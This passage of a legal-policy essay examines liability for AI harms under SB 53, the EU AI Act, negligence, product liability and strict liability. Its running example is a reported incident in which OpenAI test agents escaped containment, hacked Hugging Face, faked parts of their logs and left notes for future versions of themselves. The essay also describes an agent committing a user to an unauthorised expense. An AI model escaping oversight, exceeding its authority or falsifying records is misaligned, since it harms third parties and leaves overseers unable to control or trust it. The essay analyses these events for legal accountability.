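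The Code also has a better rule than SB 53 for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Signatories must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody died. However, the Act covers models on the European market, and the July test used both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so lawyers could argue about how much of the incident the Act covers. The Commission has made inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, but an inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law.

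European regulators learn much more about AI companies than the European public does. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the EU law makes companies give regulators the kind of information that SB 53 makes them publish. Regulators can read details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders have to trust them to act on what they read.

### False statements about safety

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes the two legal theories: that OpenAI created a public nuisance, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The second is relevant here because that law forbids misleading business practices. (It also allows the state to sue over conduct that another statute forbids, so SB 53 could come into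 the case too, although the complaint's title page does not list it.)

OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

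To win on this point, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. Even a literally true statement can do that if it leaves out something important. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that any particular person believed the statement and lost money. This makes deception much easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. The court would compare what OpenAI told people about its monitoring with the monitoring it actually did.

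OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not answer the allegation of deception. Whether OpenAI described its own tests accurately does not depend on other companies' trouble with their agents.

The Unfair Competition Law, an older consumer law, may cost an AI company more than SB 53, a new AI law. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

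The Federal Trade Commission applies a similar test to businesses throughout the United States. It asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. A claim such as "We monitor every training run" is specific enough to be false, while "We care deeply about safety" is probably too vague to count. A promise about the future is harder to challenge because companies may change their minds, but it can still mislead if the company never intended to keep it or goes on advertising it after abandoning it.

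Investors can sue a company under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. They must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Courts often presume reliance for shares traded on a large market. The law is stricter on companies when the falsehood is in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can generally sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone intended to mislead them.

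This matters to Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but it expressed less certainty in the private version. Consumer law might apply to such a report, but the company's registration statement also exposed it to claims from investors. Anthropic announced in that statement, on 10 November, that it had met its threshold. Nobody has shown that its earlier statements were unlawful, and a company's honest opinion is not fraudulent merely because METR would have put it differently. Still, a chief executive who might shade the truth in a blog post has good reason to be more careful in a registration statement.

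State officials from both parties have used consumer law against OpenAI. In June 2026, Florida's Republican Attorney General sued the company and Altman under the state's deceptive practices law. The complaint seeks to hold Altman personally liable. In August, fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Florida's, wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve its records, including any about agents that "left notes apparently for future versions" of themselves.

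A law enforcement agency can also demand evidence. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The voluntary commitments gave no official that power. The subpoena power has limits in practice, since the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of responding mostly with public information and redacted messages.

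A larger weakness of deception law is that a company can comply by saying less. A developer that never mentions the $500 million safeguard deceives nobody by not buying it. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to describe their precautions and forbidding false descriptions.

Four nonprofits have tried to use the Unfair Competition Law against the danger itself. In November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, and quote at length the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Their case is harder than Bonta's because frank warnings are the opposite of false reassurance, and because private plaintiffs, unlike the state, must show that they lost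 money or property.

### Who writes the standard

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that laws like SB 53 give legal force to companies' frameworks but let the companies decide what the frameworks contain. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, so this is one side's account. Three of the examples show how far the objection holds.

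xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Had it been, the Attorney General would have had a fairly strong case, because the company had written down a number and its model was on the wrong side of it.

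OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder for the state because the company could argue about what its framework meant. A case against Anthropic would be harder still. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Its voluntary policy still contained detailed commitments, but the legally binding framework was much less detailed and, in Gallagher's account, attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. So in February, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the framework that California enforces.

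So the objection is weakest against a company that breaks a clear rule and strongest against one that never writes a clear rule. The penalties make this worse, because they give companies little reason to keep an expensive promise and another reason not to make it. A developer that promises the $500 million safeguard in its framework and then fails to buy it risks $1 million for a single violation, while a developer that leaves the safeguard out risks no penalty.

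European law is stronger on both points. A fine of 3% of turnover would exceed $500 million for any company with a turnover above about $17 billion. Leaving the safeguard out of its framework also doesn't protect a company if the Commission decides that the Act required it. However, signatories to the Code define their own levels of acceptable risk. The Commission can reject inadequate levels, but the company proposes them first and knows more about the model.

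Defenders of SB 53 reply that nobody yet knows what the right standards are. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma: a legislature that acts early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. (Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the incident reports.)

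This is a good defence of a first law, and it explains why SB 53 relies so heavily on disclosure. But a law designed to gather evidence works only if companies report incidents, and the Hugging Face incident did not trigger a report. Uncertainty about technical standards does not justify every omission either, since California could require outside audits without deciding how to test a model. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required such audits every year, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

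Gallagher points out that audits alone would not be enough, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its thin framework. Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where a nonprofit body of experts writes the rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies employ the accountants and know their own books best, but the expert body defines what counts as profit.

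### What Congress could require

The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Barmann reports that a comprehensive bill before Congress had not passed as of mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Copying SB 53 into federal law would be the easiest course, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress may take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees, whereas California's legislature can do so fairly quickly. A federal version would therefore need an agency with the power to change which models it covers and which incidents companies must report. This argument looks stronger after the Hugging Face attack, which exposed a gap in the definition within months.

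OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for signs of hacking during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. These rules would address what went wrong in July. They would also be expensive for OpenAI's competitors, as one technology executive pointed out, and OpenAI had already paid for much of the work. Legislators can reduce that problem by keeping the $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts most start-ups.

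Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that rate, the fines would exceed the cost of the $500 million safeguard after about 16 months. Opponents blocked their bill in the Senate in September 2026.

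Amodei has called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the FAA has certified that it meets the agency's standards. Under those standards, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Under SB 53, each AI developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

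No one can measure the danger of a frontier model that precisely, and aviation engineers had decades of accidents to learn from. Congress could still set an acceptable level of risk and require developers to argue that they have met it. It would need to pay for inspectors who can judge those arguments. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

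## What people harmed by an AI system can claim in court

Public officials enforce SB 53 and the European AI Act, and any fines go to the government. To get compensation, a person injured by an AI system needs a legal claim of her own.

An AI developer's moral responsibility doesn't by itself give anyone a legal claim against it. Suppose a man drops his large dog's lead, and the dog charges at a child but swerves away. He has behaved badly, but the child is unhurt, so the parents probably have nothing to sue him for. If the dog had bitten the child, a court would ask whether he had been careless, whether his carelessness led to the bite, and what the injury cost. A frontier developer can likewise wrong millions of people by exposing them to a serious danger and still owe them no money, because the disaster never happened or because their losses don't fit any claim that courts recognise.

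The two most important claims are negligence, which covers harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. To win in negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her a kind of harm the law compensates.

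### Duty

American law generally imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, according to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). The paper adds that nobody can sue an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The claim has to be against a person or a company, just as the victim of a dog bite sues the dog's owner.

The claimant does not have to be the developer's customer. If an AI agent escaped from a badly run test and shut down a hospital's computers during an operation, the patient could argue that the developer owed her reasonable care even if she had never heard of the company.

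The duty is much weaker when another person causes the harm, since American courts do not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

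That argument depends heavily on what the company knew. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect the person threatened. Although a chatbot is not a therapist, a company that has read an alarming conversation is in a weaker legal position than one that has not. British Columbia is relying on such knowledge in its own suit, which alleges that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT.

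Courts also limit who can claim when harm spreads from one person to another. A California appeals court recently refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports. The districts sought compensation for their own losses, but the apps had allegedly harmed the children. A city that spent millions cleaning up after an AI-assisted cyberattack on its residents might face the same objection.

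### The Hand test

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated leaving out a precaution as negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss the accident would cause, *L* (*B* < *PL*). He had to decide whether it was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour. In January 1944 the barge broke loose, drifted into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The employee who should have been on board, and could have called for help, had been away for 21 hours.

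Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a precaution's cost should be compared with how much it reduces the expected harm. The $500 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.2% to 0.1%, so *B* is $500 million and the reduction in *PL* is $1 billion. A company that leaves it out is therefore negligent. The test counts strangers' losses in full, as the moral argument for the company's responsibility also requires.

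Suppose a further safeguard would cost another $800 million and cut the chance of the disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The Hand test does not require it, because it would save the public $500 million in expected losses, less than its cost. A company that had bought only the first safeguard, for $500 million, would not be liable for negligence if the disaster happened.

A real court would have no reliable figure for *P*, and juries seldom hear the formula. Judges tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But a claimant can name one precaution the company left out, and argue about what it would have cost and how much it would have helped, without measuring the total danger of the model.

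The Hugging Face break-in shows how such an argument might go. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in in September, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint. It alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Those filters would have spoiled a test of hacking, but switching them off made it more important to contain the agents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised piece of software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the agents began to break in. A jury could consider how much of a burden it would have been for OpenAI to wait another fortnight.

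### Industry custom and the company's own words

An AI company accused of carelessness will probably reply that its rivals do the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in a 1932 case, the *T.J. Hooper*. In 1928, the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that had persuaded other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a radio was cheap and an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

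Industry custom is still evidence of reasonable care, and a company that does less than its rivals will find it hard to defend itself. But matching them is not always enough. For example, when Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on protecting model weights, most did badly. If a thief stole a poorly guarded model and used it to hurt people, the developer could not escape liability simply by showing that most of the industry guarded its models just as badly.

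Under the *T.J. Hooper* case, one company's voluntary precautions also carry some legal weight against companies that don't take them. OpenAI now monitors its training runs at considerable expense, and a claimant suing a rival could cite that monitoring as proof that it is feasible and affordable. Each developer that takes such precautions therefore makes it a little riskier for the others to cut corners, even though competition may push them to do so.

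A company's own documents can help a claimant. If the company promised a safeguard in its safety framework, a jury may reasonably think the company considered that safeguard worth having. However, the framework is not a contract with the public, and breaking it is not automatically negligent. A risk report can show that the company knew about a danger, which makes it difficult for the company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

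Plaintiffs are already citing such documents in complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated but separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety. They cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research and its own admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. These are mostly claims about deception, but the same evidence could help someone suing for negligence.

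A developer's lawyers might conclude that it is better not to write down what a safeguard would cost and how many people it might save, because such records can be used against the company in court. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that the company had known of cheap ways to make a car's fuel tank safer and had rejected them to save money. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. SB 53 limits the incentive to avoid keeping records to some extent by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. American courts also generally do not let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness, so OpenAI could improve its monitoring after an incident without conceding that it had been negligent.

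### Causation

The claimant must also prove that the harm would probably not have happened if the company had been careful. "Probably" here means a chance of more than one half. The $500 million safeguard only halves the risk, so if a company leaves it out and the disaster happens, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is exactly one half. On those figures alone, every victim would lose, even though the company was clearly negligent.

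Real claimants can often offer more specific evidence than an average. An agent's logs might show that it escaped through the gap that the safeguard would have closed. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using these logs as the main evidence in such cases. That is sensible when the logs are reliable, but OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs.

Even if a company's carelessness led to the harm, courts will usually not hold it liable for consequences it could not have foreseen. A developer can seldom predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough if the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and this seems right for the Hugging Face test. Perhaps nobody predicted the route the agents took, but a company that tests whether agents can hack can foresee that they might hack something.

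Yao accepts that general foresight can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't settle how to divide blame among several contributors. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instructions were vague, but the developer could have made the agent ask before committing him to anything expensive. Courts routinely divide fault between careless people, and Yao proposes that they look for the point at which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

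Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame.

### Damage

Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries and property damage, but much less readily for purely financial losses. In 2015 a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not claim their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property.

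Much of the $1 trillion loss in the example might be like this. If an AI-assisted attack stopped card payments for a week, shops across the country would lose sales without suffering any physical damage. Suppose that courts would compensate only $400 billion of the loss. A company that left out the safeguard would be liable only for disasters that the safeguard would have prevented, which have a 0.1% chance of happening. Its expected liability would be $400 million, less than the cost of the safeguard. So a company might find it cheaper to be negligent even if every victim with a valid claim sued and won.

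### When an AI system counts as a product

In most American states, someone whose toaster catches fire can win in court by proving that the toaster was defective and that the defect injured her. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. This rule appeals to people suing AI companies because they cannot easily find out how carefully a company behaved.

A chatbot is less obviously a product. Mukherjee and Chang quote the standard American definition, which covers "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and a model running on a distant server is not tangible. Judges have also been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product, and a chatbot's answers are in some ways like a book.

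Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed over defects in the app's design, such as a lack of proper age checks, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. The distinction is hard to apply because what a chatbot tends to say depends largely on how its developer designed it. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

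The cases against OpenAI are ongoing, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the families, announced three more in October. One is on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him in philosophical conversations that life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports his father's account that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The other two cases concern adults who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

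A claimant can argue that a product's design was defective if the company could have chosen a safer one at a reasonable cost. A safer chatbot design might include checking users' ages, ending certain conversations or alerting a parent. This test is close to the Hand test, but it concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. In California, once a claimant has shown that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

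A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case that may suit this argument. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes might not be an adequate warning when the system produces a confident and detailed medical plan.

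In an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That evidence could persuade a jury that the safeguards worked reasonably well, or that OpenAI should have done more than repeat its advice after so many warning signs. The San Francisco Superior Court is handling many of these suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

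Congress could settle whether an AI system is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for people they harm (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither bill has become law.

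Product liability is also generally limited to products that a company has supplied to someone. A developer that is still testing a frontier model internally has not supplied it to anyone, so a person harmed by the test would probably have to rely on negligence.

### Responsibility for what an AI system tells people

Some claims concern false statements rather than physical injury, and in these cases courts have been fairly unsympathetic to companies that blame the AI system. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had wrongly promised a customer a discount, was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot said, as it was for the rest of its website.

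In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google's own system composes the text of these summaries, unlike a traditional search engine, which points to pages other people have written.

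Schneier thinks the ruling, if it survives, could be devastating for the feature. He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of summaries, and calculates that at that rate, 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. But if even a tiny fraction of the errors led to lawsuits, there would be a lot of them.

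American law is less settled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their services, but it probably does not cover sentences written by a company's own model.

### The revised European directive

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It settles the dispute over whether software, including AI, is a product by stating that it is. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, which could protect a hobbyist but probably not a company that releases an open-weight model to attract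 business.

A person injured by a defective AI system can claim against its manufacturer. If a company builds a defective model into a larger product, both the company and the model's maker can be liable. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's European representative can also be liable, so a woman in Lyon would not have to sue an American company in California. A business that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability for it.

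Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work.

| | Negligence in the United States | The revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| What the claimant must prove | Carelessness, causation and damage | A defect, causation and damage |
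| Injury | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to a company's property | Yes | No |
| Lost income without injury or damage | Rarely | No |
| Harm from a test before release | Yes | Probably not |

The directive also makes these cases much easier to prove. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

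Another presumption seems especially well suited to AI cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, the claimant needs to show only that this is likely, and the court will then presume it. This helps claimants a great deal in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, not just think it probable. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although a member state may remove that defence.

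### The directive that Europe withdrew

The revised directive would not help Hugging Face, because it is a company and was harmed during a test. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped a business in its position. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims, such as negligence, easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

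*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split on 22 October 2026 over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that would also cover testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

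Kokalari has a point about timing, because nobody yet knows how well the AI Act will work. But the Act lets the Commission fine a developer, and a fine does not compensate the victim. A business whose systems an AI agent had wrecked would have to rely on the ordinary law of whichever member state's courts heard the case.

The centre-right is not fully united either. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, counts the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The debate in Parliament did not oblige the Commission to propose anything.

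### The Hugging Face suit and the problem of intent

LASST's suit tests whether existing American law can deal with an agent that breaks into a computer. The complaint relies on a California computer-crime statute that forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to access it. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff. The statute would let it claim compensation for its losses, including the cost of checking its systems, but it has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *Wired* that there were "structural reasons" for this. Whatever those reasons are, a legal claim usually belongs to the person who suffered the harm, and that person may prefer not to sue.

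LASST therefore has to show an injury of its own. Its complaint states that staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This argument has some support, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis. LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would, among other things, bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the case yet.

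LASST may have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". METR found that some of the agents had described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but an agent is not an employee, and its written reasoning does not prove that any human at OpenAI knew what was happening. Section 1714.46 stops a company from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but LASST must still prove every part of its own claim, including knowledge. So the complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding finding out. The allegation that OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking a compromised system offline may be LASST's best evidence.

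Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the same difficulty to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. Ohm was more hopeful about civil claims and thought that negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices could all apply. But he told Liu that the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better. Companies face the same uncertainty. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

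Hawley, who chaired the hearing, has introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking so that both developers and operators of AI agents could face criminal charges and civil claims. It has not passed.

Accounts of the bill differ on how much fault it requires. Before Hawley introduced it, Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment." According to a more detailed Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators are liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking, and developers are liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

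A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and ignores it, whereas someone who "should have known" may simply have been careless. Carelessness is a normal reason to make a company pay compensation but an unusual reason to send anyone to prison, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Congress could reasonably keep the lower standard for civil claims and require recklessness for crimes.

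Under the version with reasonable safeguards, a case like Hugging Face's would no longer depend on what anyone at OpenAI intended. The company could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The jury would have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable, and both sides would argue about what better ones would have cost.

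## Strict liability and harms too large for a company to pay for

Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, explains it using the example of a tiger. In many places, a tiger's owner has to pay if it mauls someone, even if he built it an excellent cage. By October 2026, when Kahn was writing, the idea of applying strict liability to AI developers had a good deal of support.

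Strict liability and negligence encourage much the same precautions. A developer that had to pay for the whole $1 trillion disaster would buy the $500 million safeguard, which saves it $1 billion in expected damages. It would not buy the further $800 million safeguard, which saves only $500 million. The rules differ in who bears the loss if the disaster happens anyway. A developer with the first safeguard still has a 0.1% chance each year of causing it. Under negligence, the victims bear the loss because the developer has been careful enough. Under strict liability, the developer bears it, at an average cost of $1 billion a year, and will stop running the model if it earns less than that.

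Victims would also have less to prove. In a negligence case, a victim who knows only that the safeguard would have halved the risk can't show that leaving it out probably caused her loss. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the model caused her loss. The company would also have less reason to avoid keeping records of the precautions it rejected, because the case would no longer depend on how careful it had been.

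### Why blasting falls under the rule

American law applies strict liability to activities that courts regard as abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous". The rule grew out of the English case about the reservoir that flooded a coal mine. Many courts weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute:

- how high the risk of harm is;
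- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- whether the activity is common;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Blasting with dynamite does badly on most of these. A crew can measure the charge, clear the street and still send a rock through somebody's roof, because nobody knows exactly how the ground will break. Few people blast, and those who do it in a town expose their neighbours to a danger that the neighbours don't impose on them. Tunnels and mines depend on blasting, so an activity can be very useful and still be abnormally dangerous. Driving kills far more people, but almost everybody does it, and someone injured by a car usually has to prove that the driver was careless.

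The Institute's third *Restatement* no longer considers an activity's value to the community. For strict liability to apply, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

When courts decide whether to apply strict liability, they give weight to whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical at a yard near Chicago, and the company that ran the yard sued the chemical's manufacturer over the clean-up, which cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused in 1990 to apply strict liability. He reasoned that the leak happened because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, and that negligence law could deal with that.

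Strict liability also has limits once it applies. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that foreseeability remains central to it, even though fault does not matter. In a 1954 case from Washington State, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. The farmer could not recover under strict liability because the loss came from the mink's nervousness, not from the flying rock and shaking ground that make blasting abnormally dangerous.

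### Porcaro's case for treating AI like dynamite

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants to extend the rule to advanced AI. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) relies largely on what developers say about their own models. The models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers. Guardrails help, but nobody expects them to be perfect in such complex and unpredictable systems. Some danger to other people's computers therefore remains however careful the developer is, as some danger remains with dynamite. Porcaro suggests that a victim might claim her whole loss from either the company that hosts the model or the person who used it, and leave them to divide the cost between them.

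Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a field where the research changes every few months. This is an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior says courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. If a driverless car runs a red light, nobody needs to examine its software to see that something was wrong.

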